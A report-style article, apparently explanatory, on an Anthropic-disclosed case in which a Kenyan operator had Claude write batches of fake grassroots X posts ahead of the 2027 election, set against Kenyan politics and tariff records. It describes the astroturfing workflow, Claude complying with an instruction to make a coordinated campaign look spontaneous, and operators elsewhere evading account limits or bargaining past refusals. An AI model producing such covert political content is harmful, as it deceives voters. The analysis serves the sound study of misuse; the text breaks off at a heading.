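# GTG-54004: the Kenyan operation that used Claude to write fake grassroots posts before the 2027 election

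## What Anthropic disclosed, and the Kenyan politics behind it

GTG-54004 is the label that Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, uses for an unidentified person in Kenya who had Claude write political posts that posed as the opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic disclosed the case on 10 September 2026, eleven months before Kenya's next general election, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attempts to use Claude for harm. According to the report, the operator produced posts in batches of 50. Many praised Opiyo Wandayi, Kenya's energy minister (formally Energy Cabinet Secretary), for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the United Opposition, the alliance that hopes to unseat President William Ruto in 2027, was breaking apart, and singled out former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua and former president Uhuru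 Kenyatta for attack. Anthropic removed the account and concluded that the posts had reached no real audience. It found no evidence of government involvement and did not identify the organisation responsible.

### The September 2026 report

Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text and can write letters, software or tweets on request. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team looks for customers who use it maliciously, and the September report collects cases the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives the report's release date, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* gives its length, 154 pages.

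The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. The Kenyan operation was a small part of Anthropic's report. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covered Russian espionage, data thieves and Chinese AI labs, but did not mention Kenya.

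Nine of the cases are influence operations. The table gives Anthropic's own attribution for each.

| Label | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Audience or target | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001 | A Russian-speaking media coordinator in Bangui, for the Russian state | Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts |
| GTG-54002 | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Readers on six continents | Articles for about 70 fake news sites |
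| GTG-84005 | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Malaysian voters | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts |
| GTG-24015 | Four people producing material for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | News articles and broadcast copy |
| GTG-34001 | People working in or for three Iranian propaganda institutions | Iranians and foreign publics | Campaign plans, manuals, invented personas |
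| GTG-54006 | One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League party | Fabricated news in Bengali |
| GTG-84006 | People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonation of a real activist, profiles of individuals |
| GTG-54004 | One unidentified operator in Kenya | Kenyans | Posts in the voice of ordinary citizens |
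| GTG-84002 | One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | The Muslim Brotherhood, UN bodies | Briefings, ghost-written UN testimony |

Anthropic picked cases that it considered notable or new, so nine is not a count of all the political deception that people attempted with Claude in those months. The Kenyan case is one of the most modest of the nine. Anthropic linked most of the others to a state institution, a firm or a political movement. The Kenyan and Bangladeshi cases were the only ones it described as one person working on domestic politics with no sponsor that it could establish. The Bangladeshi operator had rotated through 29 Claude accounts and written custom software, while Anthropic reported removing a single account in the Kenyan case.

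### The terms

GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, a numbered label Anthropic gives to any actor it has seen misusing AI. The actor may be a single person.

An influence operation is an effort to shape public opinion by deception, usually about who is behind it. Anthropic's definition also depends on the intent to deceive people or influence them covertly. A minister's press office is doing ordinary politics when it publishes one-sided praise under its own name, but it is running an influence operation if it posts that praise through accounts that pose as unconnected citizens, even if everything the posts say about the minister is true.

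That second practice is called astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass. *Claude Used to Push Pro-Government Propaganda in Kenya* (2026), an article on the Kenyan technology news site Techweez, describes it as an organised effort made to look like a spontaneous grassroots movement. Anthropic used the word for the Kenyan campaign, but the heading of its case study uses "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a term Facebook popularised in 2018. Anthropic's rules for its customers prohibit this practice, in which accounts work together while misleading others about who runs them or why.

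The two terms overlap but require different evidence. An instruction to make commissioned posts look spontaneous is good evidence of astroturfing, and Anthropic can find such an instruction in its own records. Showing that a set of accounts is coordinated means examining the accounts themselves, which are on a social network that Anthropic does not run.

### The 2027 election and the people in the posts

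Kenya votes on Tuesday 10 August 2027. Voters will choose a president, both houses of parliament, county governors, county woman representatives and county assembly members, according to the electoral commission's announcement (Omondi, 2026, *IEBC gazettes 2027 election period, unveils key timelines for aspirants and campaigns*). A presidential candidate wins outright with more than half of the national vote and at least a quarter of the vote in 24 of the 47 counties; otherwise the top two go to a second round.

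A High Court judge found that the constitution required a presidential election on 11 August 2026, but suspended the decision until the scheduled vote, and the electoral commission has kept to 2027. The commission allows campaigning only from 29 May to 7 August 2027. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, so the operator was at work at least nine months before any candidate could lawfully campaign.

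William Ruto won the presidency in August 2022 with 50.49 per cent of the vote. His main opponent, Raila Odinga, the long-time leader of the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM), won 48.85 per cent. Ruto's party, the United Democratic Alliance (UDA), is the largest in a coalition called Kenya Kwanza. For two years ODM was the core of the opposition. In mid-2024, after young Kenyans protested in large numbers against a tax bill, Ruto dismissed nearly all of his cabinet and brought several ODM politicians into the new one. Kenyans call the result the broad-based government.

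The arrangement continued after Odinga died in October 2025. In August 2026 Ruto announced a ten-member team to write a joint manifesto for the election, according to a report by the Nairobi station Capital FM in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). At the same retreat Odinga's successor as party leader, Oburu Oginga, argued that ODM now had more posts in government than under an earlier power-sharing deal, allAfrica reported. On 28 October allAfrica reported that a grassroots group in the western city of Kisumu, in the party's heartland, wanted written terms before ODM committed itself to Ruto's re-election. In Kenya in 2026, "the ruling coalition" therefore means two parties that opposed each other at the last election and have not yet settled how they will contest the next one together.

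Opiyo Wandayi belongs to the ODM half. He entered parliament in 2013 as the member for Ugunja, in Siaya County in western Kenya, and led the opposition in the National Assembly as minority leader after the 2022 election. In March 2023 police arrested him and other opposition MPs during protests against Ruto's victory, and prosecutors dropped the case the next month. In August 2024 he became Ruto's Cabinet Secretary for energy. *Wandayi to Nyanza residents* (Matete, 2026) reported that by June 2026 he was urging people in the region around Lake Victoria to give up street protests and support Ruto's re-election.

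In April 2026 some lawmakers called on Wandayi to resign as minister over an irregular fuel import worth 12 billion shillings. He answered that he had not approved the import and had himself alerted the president. He was still in office on 2 November, when allAfrica carried his claim to have dismantled the political network of Siaya's governor, James Orengo, who had broken with the UDA-ODM arrangement. Praise for Wandayi could therefore both flatter him as the minister responsible for electricity prices and help him in his political job of bringing ODM's voters over to Ruto.

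Rigathi Gachagua moved the other way, from Ruto's ally to his opponent. He was Ruto's running mate in 2022 and his deputy president until October 2024, when parliament impeached and removed him. He now leads the Democracy for Citizens Party. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the impeachment but awarded him 50 million shillings because the process had violated his right to a fair hearing. allAfrica reported that after the ruling he promised to back whichever single candidate the opposition agreed on and described Kenyatta as one of his supporters.

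Uhuru Kenyatta was president from 2013 to 2022, with Ruto as his deputy. The two men fell out, and in 2022 Kenyatta supported Odinga instead. Kenyatta has served the two terms the constitution allows, so he cannot run again in 2027, but he matters as a patron. His Jubilee Party's presidential hopeful is Fred Matiang'i, a former interior minister.

These politicians and several others share an opponent, but they had not agreed on a candidate by late October 2026. In August some of them signed a memorandum promising to support a single candidate. The next day Kalonzo Musyoka of the Wiper party and Eugene Wamalwa of DAP-Kenya met Gachagua, in what allAfrica described as part of a "unity of purpose" campaign. At a rally on 21 October Matiang'i and two other party leaders repeated the promise, but one of them, Martha Karua, said the candidate would be named later, according to allAfrica. Gachagua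 has called a single candidate "not negotiable". Posts that described the alliance as collapsing targeted the unity that its leaders had told supporters was essential.

The posts were meant for X, formerly Twitter. Anthropic's case study refers to "tweets" and to a single platform, and Techweez names X. Kenyan politicians announce their positions on the site, and journalists treat what appears there as news. After the August meeting with Gachagua, Musyoka posted a slogan with the hashtag #WANTAM, a play on "one term", and Wamalwa posted a Swahili proverb about unity. Capital FM quoted both in its story. Opponents of the 2024 tax bill also organised on X and TikTok, using the hashtag #RejectFinanceBill2024. A hashtag that seems popular on X can therefore reach people who don't use the site, through radio, newspapers or street protests, which gives anyone trying to plant a message a reason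 to start there.

### One company's account

Nearly everything known about GTG-54004 comes from a single case study of just over 500 words in Anthropic's report. Kenyan newsrooms covered it the next day. Their stories, including those on allAfrica and Techweez, explain who the politicians are but quote or paraphrase Anthropic on the operation itself, so they don't independently confirm its account.

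Anthropic is well placed to describe only some parts of the operation. A social media company usually encounters an influence operation once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic can encounter it earlier, while somebody is still choosing the topics and drafting the text. Its statements about what the operator asked for and what Claude produced are the firmest part of the case, because they concern its own service.

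Anthropic wrote, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." After that point, it relies on open-source research, data from other technology companies and public reporting. Its statements about fake accounts on X and how few people the posts reached depend on these sources. Its view that the operator was "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition has even weaker support, because Anthropic inferred it from the posts' tone and hashtags.

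The case study also omits the dates of the operator's sessions, the total number of posts and the number of accounts that published them, which an outsider would need to test its claims. Most of the other eight cases list websites, account names or similar traces that a researcher can look up. The Kenyan one has a single image, of accounts amplifying content about Wandayi. Anthropic made the tool that the operator used and is reporting its own success in stopping the misuse, so it has some interest in how the case makes it look. That is a weak reason to doubt its description of the prompts, but nobody outside the company can check that description against the logs.

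## How the posts were made

According to Anthropic, the operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags to include, and told it to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from the public instead of a coordinated campaign. Claude then wrote 50 posts on that topic. The operator repeated this over several sessions.

### From talking points to the clipboard

The posts came with character counts. A post on X can normally hold 280 characters. According to X's developer page *Counting characters*, an emoji counts as two characters and a link counts as 23, however long the address is. Anthropic named two hashtags from the political posts, #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya. A post with both would use 36 characters on them, including spaces, and have 244 left for the opinion. If every post in a batch already fits the limit, nobody has to trim any before publishing.

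In several sessions Claude packaged the batch in what Anthropic calls an interactive "copy-all widget", which let the operator copy all 50 posts at once. This would be of little use for posting directly to X, where each post goes out separately, but it would help someone paste the whole batch into a spreadsheet, a scheduling program or a group chat. Organisers of paid Twitter campaigns in Kenya were already using group chats in 2021. The Mozilla Foundation's *Inside the shadowy world of disinformation for hire in Kenya* cites an influencer who said that anonymous organisers sent participants money, content and detailed instructions through WhatsApp groups. There may therefore have been another step between Claude and X, but Anthropic does not describe one.

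Anthropic also says Claude formatted the posts for "cross-platform publishing", although the company found the campaign on only one platform. The operator may have planned to use more platforms than they did, or Anthropic's wording may be loose.

### What the operator decided and what Claude added

Anthropic concluded that the campaign's operators had "completely decided" its core political messages before they used Claude. It judged that Claude helped them mainly by producing posts in volume and making them look authentic.

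The evidence for this is the operator's own input, which Anthropic could read. Anthropic describes that input in two ways. In one passage, the operator supplies topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude writes the posts. In another, the operator brings "pre-drafted topics and tweets" and has Claude "humanize and refine" them, which is closer to copy-editing. The two descriptions could be true of different sessions. The Kenyan coverage doesn't resolve the difference, since Techweez follows the first description and allAfrica blends the two.

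The operator chose the side and the argument, whether Claude was given talking points or finished drafts. It is less clear how much Claude invented. Turning a handful of talking points into 50 different remarks means deciding what each supposed citizen has noticed and how pleased or annoyed they sound. Claude made those decisions if it was given only talking points, but finished drafts would already have contained most of them.

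Even if the messages existed before the operator used Claude, the operator may not have written them. A client might have supplied the talking points, or the operator might have drafted them with a different chatbot, and Anthropic's records could look the same in either case. The second possibility is realistic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that people running deceptive campaigns may use different AI models at different stages.

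"Authenticity" here means hiding both the use of AI and the posts' common source. The operator wanted text that did not sound like a chatbot's. OpenAI found similar requests in other influence operations, where users asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. The operator also wanted 50 posts from one source to look like 50 people's opinions. Natural-sounding posts could still fail at this, for instance if all 50 made the same point on the same afternoon.

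Russian propagandists divided the work in much the same way before chatbots could do it. In 2015 the blogger Marat Burkhard told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, about his two months at a "troll factory" in St Petersburg, where hundreds of people wrote pro-Kremlin comments under false names. Managers set the topic, keywords and conclusion of each comment, and the staff wrote it. Claude did the staff's part for the Kenyan operator. The Russian staff worked in threes, with one playing a "villain" who criticised the authorities so that the other two could argue back. Anthropic mentions no staged arguments in the Kenyan case, only posts that pushed a single line.

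### Fifty posts by hand

Burkhard's account also gives a rough idea of how much time the operator saved. He told RFE/RL that his quota was 135 comments of at least 200 characters each in a 12-hour shift, or one every five minutes and 20 seconds. At that pace, one person would need about four and a half hours to write 50.

Typing speed sets a lower limit on how long a person would need to write a batch by hand. Fifty posts at X's standard 280-character limit would total 14,000 characters. At 40 words a minute, or about 200 characters, typing them would take about 70 minutes without pausing to think. A person working alone would probably take somewhere between the two estimates. Burkhard also had to publish his comments, which slowed him down, but he was often replying to colleagues, which is easier than finding 50 separate ways to raise the same subject.

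So one person could have written a batch in half a working day without AI. How much time Claude saved the operator depends on the number of batches, which Anthropic did not publish. Five batches (250 posts) would have taken less than two of Burkhard's shifts, and a hundred batches (5,000 posts) would have taken 37.

A batch of 50 posts is small by the standards of Kenyan campaigns. Mozilla Foundation researchers counted more than 23,000 tweets in 11 campaigns, an average of about 2,100 each. The operator would have needed about 42 batches to match that average, though many of the tweets in those older campaigns may have shared the same wording. In an operation aimed at Argentina, OpenAI found instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, three accounts would use up a batch within a day.

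Variety may have mattered more to the operator than speed. Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) found that pro-government networks in Kenya had repeatedly posted identical messages on X to push them up the platform's rankings. Anyone who searches for a sentence and finds it under dozens of names can see that something is wrong. If the message has 50 different wordings, that search fails, and an investigator has to compare the accounts' creation dates, posting times and hashtags instead.

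OpenAI documented a small example of this technique. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and its investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The investigators could match the posts to the generated tweets because they had the original text.

Anthropic did not publish the text of any of the Kenyan posts, so it is hard to judge how well they achieved this variety. It also wrote that the campaign pushed "identical, unified messages" about electricity prices across different conversations. This probably means that the posts made the same point in different words, since 50 copies of one sentence would go against the instruction to look spontaneous.

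### The same template for shops

The operator also used Claude to advertise Kenyan retail brands under a marketing name, with the same template, which Anthropic says was worded identically. In one commercial job, the operator had Claude turn a promotional broadcast into posts that looked like unprompted chatter, with a link in every fifth post.

In a batch of 50 posts, for example, ten would carry a link, and the links would take up 230 of the 14,000 characters available. Spacing them out probably helped disguise the posts, because a run of posts that all link to the same shop looks like advertising. Anthropic mentions the links only when describing the retail work, so the political posts may not have had any.

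A template that covers only form, such as the number of posts, their length and their tone, can be used for a shop and then for a cabinet minister. The operator changes only the topic, talking points and hashtags. LKM Company, the French advertising agency, worked in a similar way on its fake news sites. According to Anthropic, LKM's prompts fixed the layout of every article, set exact character limits and required three or four links to other pages on the site, whichever political side the article took.

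Mixing political and commercial work was not new in Kenya. Amnesty International interviewed a man who ran paid campaigns on X for both kinds of client. An operator like that would need little preparation for a political job beyond the talking points.

### A simpler method than the Bangladeshi one

The operation Anthropic labelled GTG-54006, which produced fake news for supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League, also relied on one person and fixed batches. That operator had written a program called "fake_news_3.py", which sent requests to Claude through its API, which lets software use the model without a person typing into a chat window. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator.

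Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which works out to 100 batches. The material then passed through cloud storage folders and became audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. The operator used 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

Anthropic mentions no custom program in the Kenyan case, and the copy-all widget suggests that a person was moving the text by hand. The Kenyan operator would have had to prompt and copy again for every further batch, while the Bangladeshi operator could leave much of the work to software.

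Claude's role also differed from its role in the Bangladeshi program, which was set up around emotionally charged topics and had Claude make up news stories to go with them. The Kenyan operator supplied the claims and used Claude to make them appear to come from ordinary people.

The Kenyan method required almost no technical skill, so anyone who can use a chatbot and paste text could copy it. It probably also left less for outsiders to find than the Bangladeshi operator's method, which used scripts and an output format that Anthropic could list as warning signs for other companies.

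### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic's case study gives no dates or totals, and its only indication of scale is the phrase "several sessions". Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the work was political and how much was commercial. Without dates, nobody can check whether a batch of posts followed a particular government announcement or opposition meeting, or whether the operator worked for a week or for months.

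The language of the posts is also unreported. Both published hashtags are in English, but Kenyans also post in Swahili and in Sheng, a slang that mixes the two with other Kenyan languages, and they often switch within a sentence. A batch written entirely in formal English would have imitated ordinary Kenyans less convincingly than one that switched between languages as they do.

Anthropic did not say which model the Kenyan operator used. It says the misuse in its report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that the newer Fable and Mythos models were not involved except in one distillation case. The Kenyan operator therefore used a Haiku, Sonnet or Opus model. These families differ considerably in cost and ability, but any of them can easily write short posts from supplied talking points.

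Anthropic does not say whether Claude ever refused a request in the Kenyan operation. It reports refusals in two of the other influence operations. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused some requests in full or in part, including after it recognised a document as material for political defamation. The operator bargained for milder wording and carried on.

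Claude may have refused some requests that the short case study doesn't mention. It complied with at least some, since Anthropic says it produced the batches. The requests may also have looked harmless compared with the Malaysian and Central African ones. Press officers and party volunteers write cheerful posts about electricity bills every day, and a model that refused to help with them would be refusing ordinary political work. But the Kenyan operator had also told Claude to make a coordinated campaign look spontaneous. The deception was explicit in that instruction, so Claude could have refused without knowing who the operator was or where the posts would go.

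## What the posts said, and how it compares with the record

The operator's political posts claimed that Wandayi had stopped a rise in electricity prices and that the United Opposition was falling apart. Anthropic published summaries, not the full set of posts, so readers can check only the summaries against the facts. Individual posts may have made weaker or stronger claims. Going by the summaries, the first claim was mostly true, and the second exaggerated a real quarrel.

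### The tariff increase that Kenya Power asked for

Kenyan electricity bills have two main parts. The first is the base tariff, a price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) that the Energy and Petroleum Regulatory Authority (EPRA) approves for about three years at a time. The second is a set of charges that EPRA adjusts more often, mainly to pass on the cost of fuel and changes in the shilling's exchange rate. The increase that the posts discussed was in the base tariff.

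Kenya Power, the state-controlled company that distributes electricity, applied to EPRA for a new tariff schedule on 31 March 2026. The existing one, from April 2023, had raised the base tariff in its first year and lowered it in the next two. According to Mwanaspoti's *Homes brace for new power tariffs in July*, 200 kWh cost 5,657 shillings in the first months of 2026, compared with 6,350 three years earlier. Kenya Power's revenue had fallen by 11.84 billion shillings in the year to June 2025, even though it sold more electricity. The company wanted money for, among other things, an ageing network prone to blackouts. Its new prices would have run from 1 July 2026 to June 2029, but it had not disclosed them when Mwanaspoti reported the application. The posts celebrated the end of an increase, but it is therefore unclear how large that increase would have been.

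EPRA had not approved the application and first had to hold public hearings, which it had moved from 25 May to mid-June, starting in the western city of Kisumu (EPRA, 2026). On 3 June, twelve days before the Kisumu hearing, Wandayi announced in the Ministry of Energy and Petroleum's *Press Statement on Retail Electricity Tariff Review* (2026) that the application "has been withdrawn". He attributed the decision to consultations within government and with the energy industry. But the Kenyan newspaper The Standard's *Kenya Power shelves bid to hike electricity cost after uproar* (2026) reported that the government had yielded to public pressure and directed Kenya Power to withdraw. EPRA cancelled the hearings that Friday, as Eastleigh Voice's *EPRA halts public hearings on electricity tariffs after Kenya Power withdraws review* (2026) reported.

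Wandayi did announce a real decision that spared customers a likely increase, but giving him the credit is harder to justify. The government made the decision after a public outcry, and the company that had asked for the increase was itself under state control. None of these accounts shows how much Wandayi personally did to bring about the withdrawal.

Anthropic also calls the increase "scheduled", which is too strong because EPRA could still have reduced or rejected the application. The withdrawal also did not rule out a later increase. EPRA's *Cancellation of Public Consultative Forums* (2026) kept the current tariffs in force "unless otherwise reviewed", and Wandayi later described the review as suspended. The freeze lasted at least until October, when EPRA was still applying the 2023 schedule.

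Thanking Wandayi for stopping the increase would have made little sense before the announcement on 3 June, and the cases in Anthropic's report end in August. The operator probably produced the tariff posts between those dates, which are less than three months apart.

### What happened to bills

The Standard had warned that bills could still go up because the withdrawal did not affect the other charges. Bills fell slightly in June, then rose in July. The table below gives the charges in shillings per kWh. The May and June figures are from Pulse Kenya's *What the new EPRA charges mean for your monthly electricity bill* (2026), and the July figures are from Money254's *EPRA Increases Electricity Charges for All Households* (2026). The last two rows are from Kamau's *EPRA Raises Electricity Costs by KSh4.70 per Unit in August* (2026) and allAfrica's *Consumers to Pay More for Electricity As EPRA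 Announces New October Charges* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Fuel charge | Exchange-rate charge | Total, with a small water levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3.06 | 1.10 | 4.18 |
| June | 3.14 | 0.75 | 3.91 |
| July | 3.20 | 1.48 | 4.70 |
| August | 3.51 | 1.18 | 4.70 |
| October | 3.22 | 0.87 | 4.10 |

A household that used 100 kWh a month paid about 79 shillings more for these charges in July than in June, before tax. July bills also included an inflation adjustment of 0.48 shillings per kWh. The table leaves it out because EPRA reviews it only every six months, and the later notices don't list it. By October the three charges were slightly below their May level.

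In June, Wandayi told manufacturers that the government had suspended the tariff review and that electricity had become 0.2685 shillings per kWh cheaper. The figure was right for that month, but the saving came from the exchange-rate charge, not from the withdrawal. Eastleigh Voice's *Kenyans to pay more for electricity after EPRA introduces new tariff adjustments* (2026) presented the same month's charges as an increase because customers pay them on top of the base tariff, but the charges were lower than in May. A July post could accurately have thanked Wandayi for keeping the base tariff unchanged, but not for making electricity cheaper.

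The freeze may also have a cost that customers have not yet seen. When reporters asked how the electricity sector would manage without the extra money, Wandayi said the current tariffs were sustainable. Kenya Power's profit rose to 24.99 billion shillings in the year to June 2026, but the company blamed the existing tariffs for revenue growing more slowly than sales, according to Kajilwa's *How tariff regime has slowed Kenya Power's revenue growth*. Those accounts end the day before the new prices would have started, so they cannot show what the withdrawal cost.

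### The two hashtags

According to Anthropic, the operator used #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya to make the tariff posts more visible. The word "relief" overstates the news, which was only the absence of an increase. #PoweringTheNewKenya could go with almost any good news from the energy ministry. Neither hashtag names Wandayi or a party, and Anthropic does not say who first used them.

A hashtag alone does not tie a post to the operation, because anyone on X could have used either one, including a customer pleased about the news or a ministry employee doing their job. Searching for the hashtags would bring up the operator's posts, if they are still online, mixed with posts by people who had never heard of the operator. A researcher could not tell them apart without Claude's original text or a list of the accounts.

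### The United Opposition in 2026

The Standard's *Why the United Opposition is no longer at ease* lists the alliance's six parties: Rigathi Gachagua's Democracy for the Citizens Party, Kalonzo Musyoka's Wiper, Martha Karua's People's Liberation Party, Eugene Wamalwa's DAP-Kenya, former attorney general Justin Muturi's Democratic Party, and Uhuru Kenyatta's Jubilee, represented by Fred Matiang'i. The parties had promised a single candidate but had not agreed on who it should be, how to choose or when to announce the name.

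Musyoka said in December 2025 that the alliance would present its candidate by March. Gachagua objected in January to an early announcement, saying the government would use it to divide the alliance, according to Gikandi (2026) in *Cracks in united opposition over naming of flag bearer*. The alliance still had no candidate in late May, when Ngunjiri (2026) asked in *United Opposition Unity on Trial as 2027 Flagbearer Deadline Slips* whether the delay was exposing mistrust among its members.

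The opposition leaders also disagreed over method. The Star (2026) reported in June that Karua and Matiang'i wanted to use opinion polls, while the camps of Musyoka and Gachagua preferred a negotiated deal that took account of each leader's regional support. A committee with two members from each party was supposed to prepare proposals, but its work had stalled, according to The Standard's *Opposition's unity pledge unravels as rival strategies emerge ahead of 2027*. Gachagua, Matiang'i and Karua were all absent when Musyoka launched his own presidential platform that month. Musyoka said he had planned it that way, according to allAfrica's *Kalonzo Explains Absence of Gachagua, Matiang'i and Karua At Campaign Launch* (2026).

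The Kenyan newspaper Nation described a split in the opposition over its candidate, with one faction behind Musyoka, whom Gachagua had called the opposition's "best bet", and another around Kenyatta that supported Matiang'i. Nation reported that Gachagua and Matiang'i had already quarrelled in 2025 over the place of Kenyatta's Jubilee in the alliance. Nation's *Cracks at United Opposition?* reported that Kenyatta and Gachagua later met publicly, but that insiders said the rivalry between the two camps continued.

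The two men the operator's posts targeted were therefore backing rival candidates, so anyone who wanted the alliance to look doomed had good reason to choose them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the posts mentioned this rivalry or just attacked each man separately.

The alliance also faced competition from outside its six parties. Edwin Sifuna, the senator for Nairobi, is a leading figure in Linda Mwananchi, a separate opposition movement. In February the alliance's leaders had promised to work with the wing of ODM allied to him, according to The Standard's *Opposition leaders say they will have one presidential candidate* (2026). By September Sifuna wanted to run against Ruto, and his allies said he would be on the ballot. His candidacy could split the anti-Ruto vote, but it would not be a departure from the alliance, because his movement was not a member.

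None of the six appears to have left the alliance by late October. Owiti (2026) reported in *Kalonzo, Matiang'i shut down rift claims, vow to stay united* that on 5 July Musyoka, Matiang'i, Wamalwa and Muturi promised to stay with Gachagua and Karua until the election and called talk of a split "propaganda". Politicians in a shaky alliance would say the same, so the promise is weak evidence on its own. But they also signed the August memorandum to support a common candidate, and in September Matiang'i said he would stay even if he was not chosen (allAfrica, *Matiang'i Backs Opposition Unity As Gachagua Predicts Coalition Split*, 2026).

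The posts were right that the opposition was divided, but saying in the summer of 2026 that it was "breaking apart" was an exaggeration. On 9 July, *Is it Sifuna, Kalonzo, Matiang'i or Gachagua?* (Thiong'o, 2026) described "internal wrangles, vested interests and indecisiveness" in the alliance, and a Kenyan who read that could sincerely have expected a collapse. The opposition may still break apart. Wambu's *Jitters as Opposition struggles to agree on coalition to unseat Ruto* reported that the search for a single candidate was becoming more complicated as new opposition groups appeared.

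### Why mostly true posts can still deceive

When an ordinary citizen posts about politics, readers learn both the claim and that a member of the public cared enough to make it. Fifty posts thanking a minister for a decision are reasonable evidence that it was popular, but they are no evidence of that if one person ordered them all, even if every statement about the minister is correct.

Many Kenyans were probably relieved that the increase had been called off, since there had been an outcry against it. The posts could have reflected that relief and still misled people about how many other Kenyans credited Wandayi.

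Invented speakers matter even more to the claim about the opposition, because an alliance is more likely to survive if people expect it to. If supporters seem to be giving up, a party leader is more likely to make a separate deal, and a donor may hold back money. Capital FM's headline, *AI plot to divide opposition ahead of 2027 exposed* (2026), goes further than Anthropic did. Anthropic found posts that described a split but did not say that the operator was trying to cause one. Still, the posts could have made a split more likely if enough people had believed them.

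Posts from invented citizens are harder to correct than a forged quote from a real person, as a forgery from the same political fight shows. In September, Facebook users shared a graphic in which Muturi seemed to suggest that Sifuna was working for Ruto. Nothing connects the graphic to the operator. Muturi called it fabricated, and Gichuhi (2026), in *No, Kenya's Ex-Attorney General Didn't Accuse Nairobi Senator of Being President's Agent*, a fact-check for Africa Check, found no credible record of the remark. When an invented citizen says the opposition is finished, a fact-checker has nobody to ask, and an opinion about the future can't be checked against a record.

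### One campaign or separate orders

Anthropic wrote that boosting the government while undermining the opposition's viability was "consistent with a single, coordinated electoral communications effort".

The messages do complement each other in an election. Opposition leaders have made the cost of living one of their main themes, including at the October rally covered in allAfrica's *Matiang'i, Karua and Nyoro Rally Opposition Support in Njoro* (2026). The messages can help Ruto even among voters who don't like him. A voter who believes that the government held electricity prices down has one less grievance, and one who is still angry but believes that the opposition cannot hold together may see little point in voting for it.

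The operator could also have been a contractor working for separate clients, perhaps one who wanted praise for Wandayi and another who wanted Gachagua and Kenyatta to look weak. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, so the shared method shows only that one person did all the jobs. Anthropic also describes the tariff posts as praising Wandayi in particular, and he has his own career and local rivals.

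Anthropic reported no posts in favour of the opposition, which is some evidence that the operator was not a contractor who would work for anyone. It is weaker evidence if the operator had only two political clients, because both could easily have been on the same side. A single campaign could also have hired a contractor and ordered both sets of posts.

The operator's unpublished sessions might show whether the two kinds of posts came from a single campaign or from separate orders. If both came from one set of talking points in the same sessions, a single campaign would be the better explanation, while separate instructions weeks apart would suggest separate orders.

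## How far the posts travelled

Anthropic gave the Kenyan operation the lowest of six ratings for how widely an influence operation spreads, and said it had failed "to reach or influence any real people". The low rating is plausible, but the claim that the operation reached no real people is much harder to support, because an operation can have thousands of real readers and still get the lowest rating.

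### The Breakout Scale

The ratings come from the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 paper of the same name so that researchers could compare influence operations while they were still running. Investigators using it look at how many platforms carry an operation's material and how many communities see it. In a 2022 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, Nimmo defined a community as like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or a cluster of Twitter users who follow one another. Platforms include newspapers and broadcasters as well as social networks.

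| Category | How far the material has spread | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that nobody else retweets |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, usually without attracting attention |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
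| Four | Mainstream media, which report it uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or prominent politicians, who amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then the UK's opposition leader, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | Real-world action, or a credible risk of it | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an Indian influence operation had run |

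An operation moves up the scale when its material reaches new places. Posting more to the same followers doesn't change its category. Jeremy Corbyn publicised Secondary Infektion's material, and that was enough to move the operation from Category Two to Category Five. Nimmo therefore recommended rating a long campaign moment by moment. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, usually stayed at Category Two, but one of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

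The scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Nimmo called it a measure of potential impact and wrote that measuring actual impact would take much larger sets of data, analysed afterwards. The scale also does not measure audience size. Nimmo's examples of Category One include partisan Facebook pages with thousands of followers, as long as the posts reach only people who already agree with them.

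*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale also works poorly for operations that don't need wide exposure. Anthropic made a similar point in April 2025 when it called for additional ways to assess operations that build relationships with their targets. This objection matters less in the Kenyan case, since the operator used hashtags to get attention. But a small audience could still have mattered if it included party leaders or political journalists, and the scale's lower categories don't depend on who is reading.

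### Rating the Kenyan posts

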